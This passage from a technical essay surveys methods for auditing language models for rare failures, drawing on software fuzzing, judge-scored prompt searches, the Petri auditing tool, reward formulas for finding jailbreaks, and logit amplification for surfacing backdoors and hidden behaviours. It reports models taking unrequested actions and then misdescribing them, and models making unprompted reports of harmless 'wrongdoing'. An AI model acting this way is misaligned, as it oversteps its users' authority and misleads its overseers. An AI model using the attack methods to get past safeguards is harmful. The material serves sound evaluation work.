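Gradients seem to take little computation by these standards. As a rule of thumb, computing one takes about twice as much work as a forward pass, which is a single run of the model over a text. A test that uses both therefore takes about as much work as three forward passes. Judging the reply takes the same work with or without the gradient, so a full test with a gradient takes less than three times as much work as one without. That ratio is below the bound of 4.09 for 90% confidence and far below 37.

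An auditor with gradients won't necessarily beat one who samples at random. A ratio below the bound doesn't guarantee a win, and with equal regions the auditor with gradients would lose at a ratio of 3 and 90% confidence. More importantly, Böhme and Paul assume an ideal systematic tester that hits each error region exactly once. They note that no real technique does this, since even tests that cover every path through a program can miss errors. For software, the assumption means the bound favors systematic testing, and real tools should lose at lower ratios.

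A gradient gives much less information than the ideal tester has. It doesn't show where one kind of failure ends and another begins. A search that follows gradients may keep returning to the same failure, or stall before it reaches any. It may also need many gradients to construct one test. If it needs 100 gradients per test, the ratio is about 300 rather than 3.

Two other assumptions fail for language models. First, Böhme and Paul assume that errors are deterministic, so an input that fails once always fails. They allow for programs whose behaviour depends on timing by counting the timing as part of the input. An auditor could likewise count the random numbers behind a model's replies as part of the input, but only if the auditor can control them. Second, the random tester draws uniformly from all possible inputs, and nearly all random strings of tokens are gibberish. The auditor would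 have to choose a realistic set of prompts first, and any confidence would apply only to that set.

The cost ratio c still depends on the cost of each test when the target is a language model. If a program runs in a nanosecond and the analysis takes a millisecond, c is about a million. If a query and its judgement cost two cents and the analysis adds one cent, c is 1.5. Analysis is more attractive when queries are expensive, provided that it reduces the number of queries needed.

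The direct evidence for language models comes from very small ones. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a model would produce a given token when the event was too rare for random sampling. Searching for inputs that produce the token and extrapolating from the model's logits both gave better estimates than random sampling, and searching did better than extrapolating.

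Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested models of one, two and four layers on outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Whether random sampling is feasible in this range depends on the auditor's budget and on whether one example is enough, though Parulekar and Liu call it infeasible throughout. At 10 queries a second, finding a first example takes on average under three hours for a 1-in-100,000 output and over three years for a 1-in-a-billion output. For the rarest outputs, the existing input searches often found no example and returned an estimate of zero, even though they used gradients.

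Parulekar and Liu's own method works on the model's activations. It splits one very unlikely event into a series of likelier ones, each of which brings the activations closer to producing the output. Coverage guidance helps on "bad!" in much the same way, by replacing a single 1 in 4.3 billion chance with four much easier steps. Both methods need a score that rises before the failure occurs.

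## Guiding the search with the model's replies

A guided search uses the result of each test to choose the next. Grey-box fuzzers use code coverage for this, but an auditor who sees only text has to find early signs of progress in the model's replies.

### How coverage gives partial credit

AFL's markers record every jump from one block of code to another. After each run, the fuzzer compares this record with those of earlier inputs. It keeps the input if the program made a new jump, or made a familiar jump noticeably more often, such as twice instead of once. It ignores small differences in large counts, such as 102 jumps instead of 101, because otherwise too many inputs would look new. It then alters copies of the inputs it has kept by flipping bits, changing numbers, and deleting or inserting chunks.

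Most altered copies make the program do the same few things. Böhme and colleagues give the example of an image-reading library, where perhaps 90% of the altered copies of a valid image end up in the code that rejects invalid files, as do 99.999% of the altered copies of an invalid one. They also ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the names used in a compiled program. Of the paths AFL found, 10% had each received between 1,000 and 100,000 inputs, while 30% had received only one.

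AFLFast, which Böhme and colleagues published in 2016, changes only how AFL divides its effort. AFL makes about the same number of copies each time it returns to a seed, often 80,000. AFLFast starts with few and sets the number to

$$\min\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{2^{s}}{f},\; M\right)$$

Here s is the number of times the fuzzer has picked the seed, and f is the number of inputs so far that took the same path as the seed. α is AFL's estimate of how much effort the seed should get, β is a constant that keeps the early rounds short, and M is an upper limit on the effort. The effort doubles each time the fuzzer picks the seed again, but shrinks if many other inputs have taken the same path.

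Böhme and colleagues compared AFLFast with AFL on six tools from one software package, starting every run from an empty file. They ran each fuzzer eight times per tool, for 24 hours on nm and six hours on the others. On nm, AFLFast found six previously unreported vulnerabilities about seven times faster than AFL on average, and three more that AFL missed in all eight runs. On three of the other tools, neither fuzzer found any crashes. A separate team then ran both on 150 programs from a hacking competition, where AFLFast exposed errors 19 times faster on average. In one run, though, AFLFast missed four errors that AFL found, while finding seven that AFL missed.

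These gains depend on the starting input. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, reran the comparison on nm. Starting from an empty file, AFLFast found a median of 1,239 crashes in 24 hours and AFL found 448. When both started from a small valid program, the medians were 24 for AFLFast and 23 for AFL.

### Replacing internal access with knowledge of the input

Klees and colleagues also switched off AFL's coverage feedback, which turns it into a black-box fuzzer, and tested it on the video software FFmpeg. The table gives the median number of crashes after 24 hours.

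| Fuzzer | Starting from an empty file | Starting from one valid video |
|---|---|---|
| AFL without coverage | 0 | 5,000 |
| AFL | 382.5 | 102 |
| AFLFast | 369.5 | 129 |

The black-box fuzzer, which doesn't use coverage, found no crashes when it started from an empty file. Starting from a single valid video, it reported 5,000, more than either grey-box fuzzer. The size of that lead is doubtful. AFL uses coverage to recognise repeated crashes, so the black-box count may include many more duplicates, and the round number may just be where the tool stopped saving crashes. These problems are less likely to explain the increase from zero to thousands.

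A tester can build much more knowledge into the inputs than one good seed provides. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random but valid C programs. It follows a grammar, a set of rules for how the parts of a program fit together, and avoids the 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined. Yang and colleagues used these programs for differential testing, in which they ran each program through several compilers and, when the results differed, suspected the compilers in the minority.

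Over three years, researchers using Csmith, a random program generator, reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in 11 compilers. The five commercial compilers each crashed and produced wrong code within a few hours of testing. In a one-week comparison with four other generators, Csmith found 86 distinct crash errors, while the others found 33, 20, 14 and 9. All five generators had the same access to the compilers, so the difference came from the programs they produced.

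Coverage would have been a poor guide to these bugs. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's test suite, the share of the compiler's code that the tests ran rose only from 75.13% to 75.58%. They guess that the bugs depend on unusual combinations of language features, which a count of executed lines doesn't capture.

Language models can write realistic requests on almost any subject, so an auditor gets a good input generator without building one, whereas Csmith took 40,000 lines of code. But unlike Csmith's programs, most requests to a model have no single correct result, so the auditor still has to solve the oracle problem separately.

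Yang and colleagues also found that common bugs hid rare ones until developers fixed the common ones. The researchers spent most of their effort on two open-source compilers, partly because those compilers' developers fixed bugs quickly. A company is unlikely to retrain its model during an audit, so an auditor will usually have to make the search score failures lower once it has found them, or it will keep finding the same ones.

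### Web services tested with and without their code

Web APIs are probably the closest software parallel to a model behind an API. Each one has endpoints, which are addresses for operations such as "create an order", and usually a schema that lists the endpoints and the data they accept. Every reply carries a status code. Codes starting with 2 mean success, those starting with 4 mean the request was at fault, and 500 usually means the server's code failed.

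A black-box fuzzer can use these status codes to measure partial progress. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) describes EvoMaster as one of the few web API fuzzers that work both with and without source code. Its black-box mode originally recorded which status codes each endpoint had returned. EvoMaster's developers extended this record for the carmaker Volkswagen. According to *Fuzzing REST APIs in Industry* (2026), it now also tracks which of the schema's example values the tests have used, and whether the requests containing them succeeded.

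*Open Problems in Fuzzing RESTful APIs* (2022) compares seven black-box fuzzers on 19 web APIs, with ten one-hour runs each. On average, they ran between 33.6% and 56.8% of the code. The researchers then ran EvoMaster with and without guidance from the code, and guidance raised average coverage from 45.4% to 52.9%. This second experiment measured coverage differently, so its figures can't be compared directly with those from the first. Access to the code added 7.5 percentage points, while the best and worst black-box tools were 23 points apart. Some of that gap comes from mundane problems. Four of the seven tools failed to send any requests until the researchers corrected details in the schemas.

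More coverage did not always mean more faults, as four of the APIs show.

| Web API | Code covered, without and with code access | Average faults found, without and with code access |
|---|---|---|
| js-rest-ncs | 60.7%, 83.2% | 6.0, 6.0 |
| catwatch | 41.1%, 50.0% | 18.0, 23.7 |
| realworld-app | 24.6%, 24.4% | 25.0, 30.5 |
| cyclotron | 31.2%, 31.3% | 32.2, 30.9 |

Code access helps most when it lets the fuzzer measure how close a failed request came to succeeding. *Search-Based Fuzzing For RESTful APIs That Use MongoDB* (2025) describes an extension to EvoMaster for services that query a database. When a query finds nothing, the fuzzer calculates how close the nearest stored record came to matching, and favors requests that narrow the gap. On six APIs, this raised average coverage from 43.8% to 52.7%. The four black-box tools in the comparison averaged between 28.3% and 39.5%, although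 one, ARAT-RL, came first on two of the six APIs.

The average number of faults rose only from 51.8 to 52.8. The paper attributes this to the many faults in web APIs that are in the code that checks incoming requests, which a tester can reach without knowing anything about the rest of the program. If the same holds for language models, an API-only audit will find many of the common failures, and deeper access will mostly help find the others.

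Black-box and white-box testing also work well together. Martín López compared a black-box tool with white-box EvoMaster on four web APIs, using over 40 million calls, and found that neither was better overall. Using the black-box tests as seeds for the white-box search gave the best results in most cases. An outside auditor could similarly hand the most suspicious conversations to someone who can examine the model's internals.

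### Scoring each reply with a judge

An auditor testing a language model can replace coverage with a judge's score. The auditor starts from a set of prompts, has a second model rewrite them, sends the rewrites to the target, and has a judge score each reply from 0 to 10. The highest-scoring prompts become the seeds for the next round.

As in the "bad!" example, how many queries this saves depends on whether the score rises before the search finds a failure. Suppose a failure needs four changes to a prompt, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing in a rewrite. On average, the search takes about 80 queries if the score rises after every change, and 160,000 if it stays at zero until all four are in place.

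Scores based on a model's replies are noisier than coverage, because the same prompt can get a harmless reply one time and an alarming one the next. Before using high-scoring prompts as seeds, an auditor can send them again to filter out most of those that scored well by luck.

### Agents that hold the conversation

Some failures develop only over several turns, so rewriting single prompts won't find them. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits, in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a plain-language description of a scenario to try. An auditor model then plans a conversation with the target, writes the system prompt and the user's messages, and makes up tools and their results. It can also prefill the target's reply. A judge model then scores the transcript from 0 to 1 for qualities such as deception and flattery.

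The auditor model reads each reply before choosing its next move, so the replies guide the search. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and continue differently, much as a fuzzer returns to a promising seed. This works through an ordinary API when the client sends the whole conversation with every request and can omit any part of it. The judge's score arrives too late to steer the conversation, but researchers use it to decide which transcripts to read and which scenarios to improve.

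Model audits use few queries by fuzzing standards. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each tried 181 seed instructions on every target, producing 362 transcripts per target. An example in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, limits an audit to 20 turns. With that limit and no rollbacks, 362 conversations would take at most 7,240 replies from the target.

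Long conversations cost more per reply because each request resends the conversation so far. With 100-token messages, 500-token replies and the Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, a 20-turn conversation costs about 66 cents, compared with 21 cents for 20 separate questions. The full set of 362 conversations would cost roughly $240 per target, not counting the auditor and the judges.

Anthropic's first trial tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions, all through a public API. In some scenarios, models working as agents for a fictional company discovered wrongdoing and tried to report it without being asked. Some did this even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. The 2026 audit found that Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when questioned. A test that stopped after the action would have missed the misdescriptions.

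Anthropic warns that the scores mean little in absolute terms and are mainly useful for comparing models, because 181 scenarios can't represent everything users do. A model can also score low because it didn't notice an opportunity to behave badly. To make the tests harder to recognise, Anthropic placed these opportunities later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material. Several models then took less unprompted action, and the transcripts suggested that some had overlooked the opportunity.

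An auditor can record how far the model got in a test scenario. For example, if the scenario includes an incriminating memo in a folder, the tool log shows whether the model opened it. This is a crude form of coverage that needs no access to the model's internals, and a search could give a scenario partial credit when the model opens the memo.

According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Version 3 has an add-on that runs tests with a model's real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it. An outside auditor may need the company's help to get the prompt and software, even though they contain no information about the weights.

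### Training a model to find failures

An auditor can also train an investigator model to write the prompts, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. This requires the investigator's weights but only text from the target. In each step, the investigator writes a batch of prompts, the target answers them, and a judge gives reply i the score rᵢ. A simple version of the method then changes the investigator's weights in the direction

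$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla \log \pi(x_i)$$

where r̄ is the average score in the batch and π(xᵢ) is the probability with which the investigator wrote prompt xᵢ. ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the investigator's weights. Prompts that scored above average become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

Training for 500 steps with 64 prompts each would take 32,000 queries, or $320 at a cent each, plus the cost of the judge and the training. The investigator can then write new prompts for the same failure at little extra cost, and the auditor can try them on other models. The main drawback is that the formula doesn't reward variety, so the investigator may settle on the first kind of prompt that works and stop finding others.

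### When every reply is the same refusal

If every reply in a batch gets the same score, as when the target refuses every request, rᵢ − r̄ is zero for all of them and the investigator learns nothing. If one prompt in 10,000 succeeds, a batch of 64 has a 0.6% chance of containing a success, so it takes about 157 steps on average to get the first useful batch. By then the auditor has sent about 10,000 queries, as many as an unguided search needs.

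Searches that rewrite prompts get stuck on the same plateau. One prompt might produce a failure once in 1,000 replies and another once in a million. The first is much closer to a failure, but an auditor who tries each prompt once will almost certainly get two refusals. Being 95% sure of seeing the first prompt fail takes about 3,000 queries, and running that many on each of 1,000 candidate prompts would cost $30,000. Token probabilities or signals from inside the model might reveal the difference much more cheaply.

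Asking the judge to grade refusals may not help. If a longer or more apologetic refusal is no closer to a failure, the search will only favor long apologies. AFLFast's approach helps a little. An auditor can put less effort into prompts whose rewrites all get the same refusal and more into those whose rewrites get varied replies. Anthropic suggests trying draft scenarios on older models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. That shows whether a scenario can work, but not how close a newer model is to failing.

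A search can be making progress even if it has gone a long time without finding a failure. When Klees and colleagues ran AFL on an image converter, the median run had found no crashes after 13 hours but had found 40 after 20 hours. During those first 13 hours, though, AFL could use code coverage to guide its search, and a search that gets only identical refusals has no comparable signal.

Many failures produce graded replies. In Anthropic's whistleblowing scenarios, for example, average scores fell when the researchers gave the model less freedom to act or removed the company leaders' part in the wrongdoing. The table gives my rough division of failures, which will vary between models.

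| Failure | What changes before the full failure | Difficulty for the search |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | How much the model praises or agrees | The judge may mistake politeness for flattery |
| Bias | The gap in approval rates between matched requests | Small gaps take many queries to measure |
| Drift over a conversation | The score from one turn to the next | Long conversations cost more |
| Harmful action by an agent | How many steps towards the action it takes | The model may overlook the opportunity |
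| Compliance with a dangerous request | Often nothing, if the model refuses outright | No partial credit |
| Failure that needs a specific trigger | Often nothing until the trigger is complete | No partial credit |

Even a graded signal can be too expensive to follow. If a model approves about half of all loan applications, an auditor needs roughly 100 queries per name for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap in approval rates. Detecting a two-point gap with the same probability takes about 10,000 queries per name, or $200 for a single comparison. This favors starting with scenarios where the gap is already large.

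### Comparing search methods fairly

Anyone who develops a new search method will want to show that it beats the old ones, and it is easy to do this by accident. Klees and colleagues examined 32 fuzzing papers and found a problem with the evaluation in every one. Their recommendations apply to searches for model failures with few changes:

1. Run each method many times. In one run on nm, AFL found about 1,200 crashes, and in one run AFLFast found about 800. The medians over 30 runs were about 400 and 1,250, the other way round. Klees and colleagues also recommend a statistical test to check that a difference is unlikely to be chance.
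2. Give every method the same budget, and make it large enough. With one set of seeds, AFLFast was ahead of AFL after six hours, but after 24 hours AFL had found 14 crashes and AFLFast 8. For a model behind an API, the budget should be in queries or dollars rather than hours, and should include calls to the judge and the auditor model.
3. Try several sets of seeds, and publish them. A method that wins from poor seeds may have no advantage from good ones.
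4. Test on a varied set of targets. AFLFast had a clear advantage on the compiler tools, but not on the two programs that process images and video.
5. Count distinct known bugs. Klees and colleagues traced some 57,000 supposedly unique crashes in one program to just nine bug fixes. AFLFast had produced far more of these crashes than AFL, but its lead in actual bugs was small and not statistically significant.

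The last rule matters especially for language models, because an investigator can easily produce 1,000 differently worded prompts that all expose the same weakness. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) likewise prefers known bugs as a measure over coverage, which is only a proxy for them. Researchers may still look inside the target to measure how well a black-box method performed. But *Web Fuzzing Commons, Dataset, Guidelines and Evaluations to Support Experimentation* (2025) points out that the method is no longer black-box if they use code coverage to choose which tests to keep.

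Researchers have been slow to follow this advice. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 later fuzzing papers and found that authors took "a sufficient number of trials" to mean anything from three to 20. They also tried to reproduce the results of eight papers and could not fully support their claims.

Tests on known bugs can also mislead if researchers planted the bugs. Schloegel and colleagues note that LAVA-M, a once popular benchmark, contains artificial bugs that are easy for fuzzers to find and don't resemble real ones. Model organisms may have the same weakness, since their developers also choose which flaws to add. It would be safer to test a search method on older models as well, using failures their users have reported.

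## Using token probabilities and embeddings where the API gives them

When every reply is a refusal, an auditor can't easily tell which prompts are closer to causing a failure. Jones and colleagues point out that a single reply shows only whether the failure occurred, while the elicitation probability, the chance that a prompt produces the failure, is continuous. An API that returns token probabilities can let the auditor calculate part of that probability directly instead of estimating it from thousands of replies.

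### Measuring a reply without waiting for it

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the text before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose a harmful reply has six tokens, with probabilities 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is one in a million. An auditor who samples replies will see this one about once in a million requests, which cost $10,000 at a cent each. Measuring its probability to within about 10% requires seeing it roughly 100 times, which costs about $1 million. If the API scores text that the auditor supplies, the auditor can get all six probabilities from one request by sending the prompt and the reply together.

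Testers can use the same score to rank prompts. If a harmful reply has a probability of one in 1,000 after one prompt and one in a million after another, they can measure the difference with two requests. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes a search based on this idea. Researchers trained an investigator model to write prompts that make a chosen text as probable as possible. Their main target was Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model.

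### What a list of the top 20 tokens hides

Many APIs don't return probabilities for text the user supplies. According to *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), some closed APIs return them only for tokens the model generates. An auditor with prefill can partly work around this by supplying the reply one token at a time and looking up each next token in the list of probabilities the API returns. But the list usually contains at most 20 tokens, and the one the auditor needs may be missing.

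The first token of a harmful reply is likely to be missing from the API's list of top tokens when the model normally refuses, because nearly all the probability then goes to the usual openings of a refusal. Suppose a harmful reply has four tokens, with probabilities 0.00001, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so the whole reply has a probability of one in a million. If the first token is missing from the list and the least likely token listed has a probability of 0.00003, the auditor knows only that the missing token is no likelier than that. The auditor can easily read the other three probabilities after prefilling the first token, but the whole reply could still have any probability from zero to three in a million. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) describes this limit in general terms.

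Counting missing tokens as zero gives a lower bound on the true probability. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a paper on protecting student exercises from AI cheating, warns that this fails if the API rescales the listed probabilities to add up to one. If the listed tokens account for 80% of the probability at each step, each will look 25% too likely, and over a 50-token reply the error multiplies to a factor of about 70,000.

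The cutoff does little harm when the answer is one of a few expected words. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) tested models as judges that give yes-or-no verdicts on reasoning, and limiting the probabilities to the top 20 tokens changed the AUROC by less than 0.0001. Even if the target returns no probabilities, an auditor can choose a judge that does. The gain over a plain verdict may be modest, since between 68% and 96% of the judges' probabilities were close to zero or one. The cutoff can also cause failures on simple questions. With one wording, the provenance study had to drop five GPT-4o-mini results because "yes" or "no" was missing from the returned tokens.

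Measures that depend on less likely words are less reliable when the API returns only top-k lists. For example, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes a safety diagnostic that tracks a fixed set of words and doesn't work reliably from these lists.

### One failure, many wordings

The probability of one reply is also only part of the failure rate, which is the sum of the probabilities of every reply that shows the failure. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives the example of a model that can report the same coin toss as "Heads" or "The coin landed on Heads". Dangerous advice has far more possible wordings. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of only ten tokens, too many to go through one by one. If a model reasons before answering, the probability of its answer also depends on that reasoning.

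Importance sampling estimates the sum from a manageable number of replies. The auditor samples replies from a second model, q, that fails much more often than the target p, and corrects for the difference:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Phi(y_i)\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

Φ is 1 if a reply is a failure and 0 otherwise. If 250 of 500 replies sampled from q are failures, and each failure is 100,000 times more likely under q than under the target, the estimated failure rate is 0.5/100,000, or five in a million.

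A suitable q is hard to find because it has to fail often, but in the same words the target would use. Otherwise it will rarely or never produce the target's most likely failures, and most estimates will be too low. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) builds q by changing the target's activations and estimates failure rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the target's weights instead. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of q. Both methods need access to the target's internals to build q, although the correction uses only token probabilities.

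### Guiding a search past the refusals

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used the same ratio of probabilities to guide a search. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* summarises the work, in which Transluce trained investigator models to write realistic prompts that bring out a behaviour described in plain language. The search needs a reward that rises before the target has failed even once. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), which reuses the method, gives the reward for a prompt x as

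$$\lambda S(x,y) + \ln p(y \mid x) - \ln q(y \mid x)$$

The reply y comes from q, a source that shows the behaviour more readily than the target. S scores how strongly the reply shows the behaviour, and λ sets how much that score counts. The target only has to assign the reply a probability, not write it. A prompt that makes a harmful reply 1,000 times more likely raises the reward by 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), even if every reply sampled from the target is still a refusal.

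Transluce calls this measure the propensity bound, or PRBO, because its average gives a lower bound on how often and how strongly the target shows the behaviour. For example, suppose q produces two failing replies, each half the time, and the target produces them with probabilities of one and four in a million. The ratios p/q are two and eight in a million, and the average of their logarithms is the logarithm of four in a million. The target's true failure rate is at least five in a million. The average of the logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average, which is why the measure is a lower bound. The bound can be far too low if q's wording is unlike the target's, so a low value is weak evidence of safety.

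The investigators found previously unknown failures, including models that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. All the targets were open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Computing the reward doesn't require access to the weights, but it does require an API that returns the probability of every token in a supplied text. A list of the 20 most likely tokens at each position would usually omit the ones the reward depends on.

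### Amplifying the difference between two models

Auditors can also use token probabilities to find out what training has changed. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in 2025, compares a model's logits before and after a stage of training and exaggerates the difference:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

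Suppose training raises one token's logit from −6 to −4, while its two competitors stay at 2 and 1. The token's probability rises from about one in 4,100 to one in 550. With α = 1, amplification raises its logit to −2 and its probability to one in 76. The software samples a token from the amplified probabilities, adds it to the text for both models, and repeats.

Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. Amplification raised the rate of harmful replies to an unrelated question from one in 10,000 to one in 30. In another test, Goodfire used a model trained to produce a hostile phrase whenever a trigger appeared. On random prompts without the trigger, amplification raised the share of replies with the phrase from one in 5,000 to one in 50.

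Amplified sampling overstates how often a failure occurs, as Goodfire notes, and too large an α produces incoherent text. An auditor who finds a harmful reply this way can score it under the unamplified model to learn how likely that exact wording is. *Predicting rare LLM failures* describes a related method that estimates failure rates. It mixes a model's logits with those of a version that no longer refuses, measures how often different mixtures fail, and extrapolates to the original model. This takes about 30 times fewer samples.

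In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) used amplification to recover false facts that other researchers had trained into models. They left out the chat markers, gave the model an empty string or a single word such as "The", and let it continue. They tested five sets of facts in each of four models, and a grader scored the results from 1 to 5 by how many specific facts the method recovered. It scored higher than the Activation Difference Lens, which reads the models' activations, in 18 of the 20 cases, tied in one and scored slightly lower in one. The table gives average scores for the two models that the researchers also tested without amplification.

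| Method | Access | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | activations of both models | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Vague openings, no amplification | raw continuation | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Vague openings with amplification | logits of both models | 4.5 | 3.3 |

On the small model, raw continuation alone did better than the activation method, so most of the gain didn't come from the logits. On the larger model, the facts rarely appeared without amplification.

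Using this method through an ordinary API would be awkward. A 300-token reply takes 600 requests, because the auditor must query both models for every token. The method considers only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one. If that token has a probability of 0.5, at most 11 tokens qualify, and a top-20 list covers them. If it has a probability of 0.05, up to 191 could qualify, so the list may miss some. Vague openings make such low probabilities more common.

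### Matching a method that reads the weights

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* makes the most direct comparison with weight access. It tests two methods on *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they don't disclose when asked.

One method, which needs the weights, subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and keeps only the strongest direction of change in each resulting matrix. An earlier post, *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, explains the reasoning, which rests on a guess that the strongest direction holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training not to confess. If so, removing the weaker ones should leave a model that confesses. Each stripped-down model answered 15 questions about its quirks. An investigator model then received the replies and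 succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

The success rate was 85–98% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18–38% for models that had learned it from example conversations. According to the post, ordinary prompting succeeded about 40% of the time on the second group. AuditBench also suits the method, because each model has exactly one hidden behaviour. On a model with 52 biases, the strongest direction alone revealed none of them, and keeping two or three directions revealed three biases.

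The other method, adversarial decoding, amplifies the difference between the logits of the fine-tuned model and those of a reference model, which brings up tokens the fine-tuned model would almost never produce in normal use. According to the model-diffing paper, adversarial decoding matched the performance of the weight-based method. It also worked with a safety-prompted reference in place of the original model. This matters for outside auditors because companies seldom offer the model from before fine-tuning. The paper calls the method black-box, but it is grey-box in the sense used here because it needs logits.

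Other methods compare two models on fixed texts instead of generating text from amplified logits. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs a model and its fine-tuned version over ordinary web text and counts which tokens fine-tuning boosts most often. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher logit even in unrelated text. On models with deliberately added biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. Many boosted tokens remain unlikely, so a list of the 20 most likely tokens would probably omit them.

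Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, needed only the top five. They looked for models that someone had corrupted by slipping bad examples into the training data, so that the model inserts a chosen name or sentence whenever it does one kind of task. Their method works in two stages:

1. Give both models the same texts from 141 kinds of task, and pick the three kinds on which their token probabilities differ most.
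2. Sample replies to those tasks, and look for wording that keeps appearing in the fine-tuned model's replies but never in the original's.

Comparing token probabilities located the corrupted task at least as well as comparing the models' activations. Five tokens are probably enough because the first stage averages over many positions and doesn't have to identify any particular rare word. But the list of tasks has to include the corrupted one, and the API has to return probabilities for supplied text.

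### Noticing that the model has changed

An auditor can check whether a model has changed by requesting a single token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", request one token, and record the list of probabilities the API returns. These probabilities vary between identical requests, partly because the provider processes each request alongside other customers' requests, so they average ten requests from each date and test whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain.

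This test could detect a single step of fine-tuning on five small open-weight models. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that use only text. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found likely changes at several of them, about one or two per endpoint per year. The test can't distinguish a retrained model from replaced hardware, but it shows an auditor when to repeat earlier tests. It works only where the API returns probabilities. In 2025, 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

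### Recovering part of the model from its outputs

Token probabilities also leak information about the model itself. Chauvin and colleagues cite two 2024 papers that used these probabilities to recover a model's final layer and its hidden dimension, the length of the vectors passed between layers.

The leak occurs because the final layer multiplies a vector h by a matrix W to get the logits, z = Wh. If h has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, every possible set of logits is a combination of the same 4,096 columns of W. Someone who collects the logits for 5,000 prompts will find that at most 4,096 of the sets are linearly independent, which reveals the length of h. The sets also determine W, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

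The final layer alone is of little use to an auditor, who can't calculate activations or gradients for a new prompt without the other layers. But revealing it discloses a company's trade secret.

### Three things called embeddings

Many companies sell an embedding service that turns a text into a single vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. An auditor can use these vectors to group thousands of failing replies, find likely duplicates, or choose prompts unlike those already tried. This requires no access to the target model, and any embedding model will do, including one on the auditor's own computer. But the vector describes only the text and usually comes from a different model, so it contains no information about how the target processed that text.

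The target's input embeddings are the vectors it looks up for each token before its first layer. They are part of the weights, so an auditor can read them only in an open-weight model or with the company's permission. They show which tokens the model starts out treating as similar. An auditor without access to them can use another model's. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that picks points in a continuous space, converts each to the nearest tokens of a surrogate model, and sends only the resulting text to the target. Nearby points may still get very different replies.

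An auditor can also skip the lookup and feed vectors directly into the model. These vectors don't have to match any token, so the auditor can try a point halfway between two words or change an input by a tiny amount. Ordinary chat APIs don't accept vectors, so the auditor needs the weights or a special interface from the company. A failure found this way may not correspond to any text a user could type. Choosing which way to move the vectors also takes many queries without gradients. With 4,096 numbers per token, testing a small change to each number takes 4,096 queries for a single token of the prompt, plus one for comparison.

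## Judging what activations and gradients would add

With gradients, an auditor could get all 4,096 of those numbers for every token in the prompt from a single calculation, but may not find more failures as a result. Software testers have spent decades on a similar question. Most programs have no gradients, but a tester with the source code can analyse it for as long as the budget allows, and the results have been mixed.

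### Solving for an input

Symbolic execution makes the most thorough use of source code. The tool represents each variable as a formula instead of a particular value, and records the condition for taking each side of every branch. Together, the conditions along a path describe all the inputs that follow it.

Suppose a program reads two whole numbers, a and b. If a is greater than 100, it sets c to a − 2b, and otherwise it sets c to b. It crashes if c is 7. One crashing path requires a > 100 and a − 2b = 7, which an equation solver might satisfy with a = 101 and b = 47. The other requires a ≤ 100 and b = 7.

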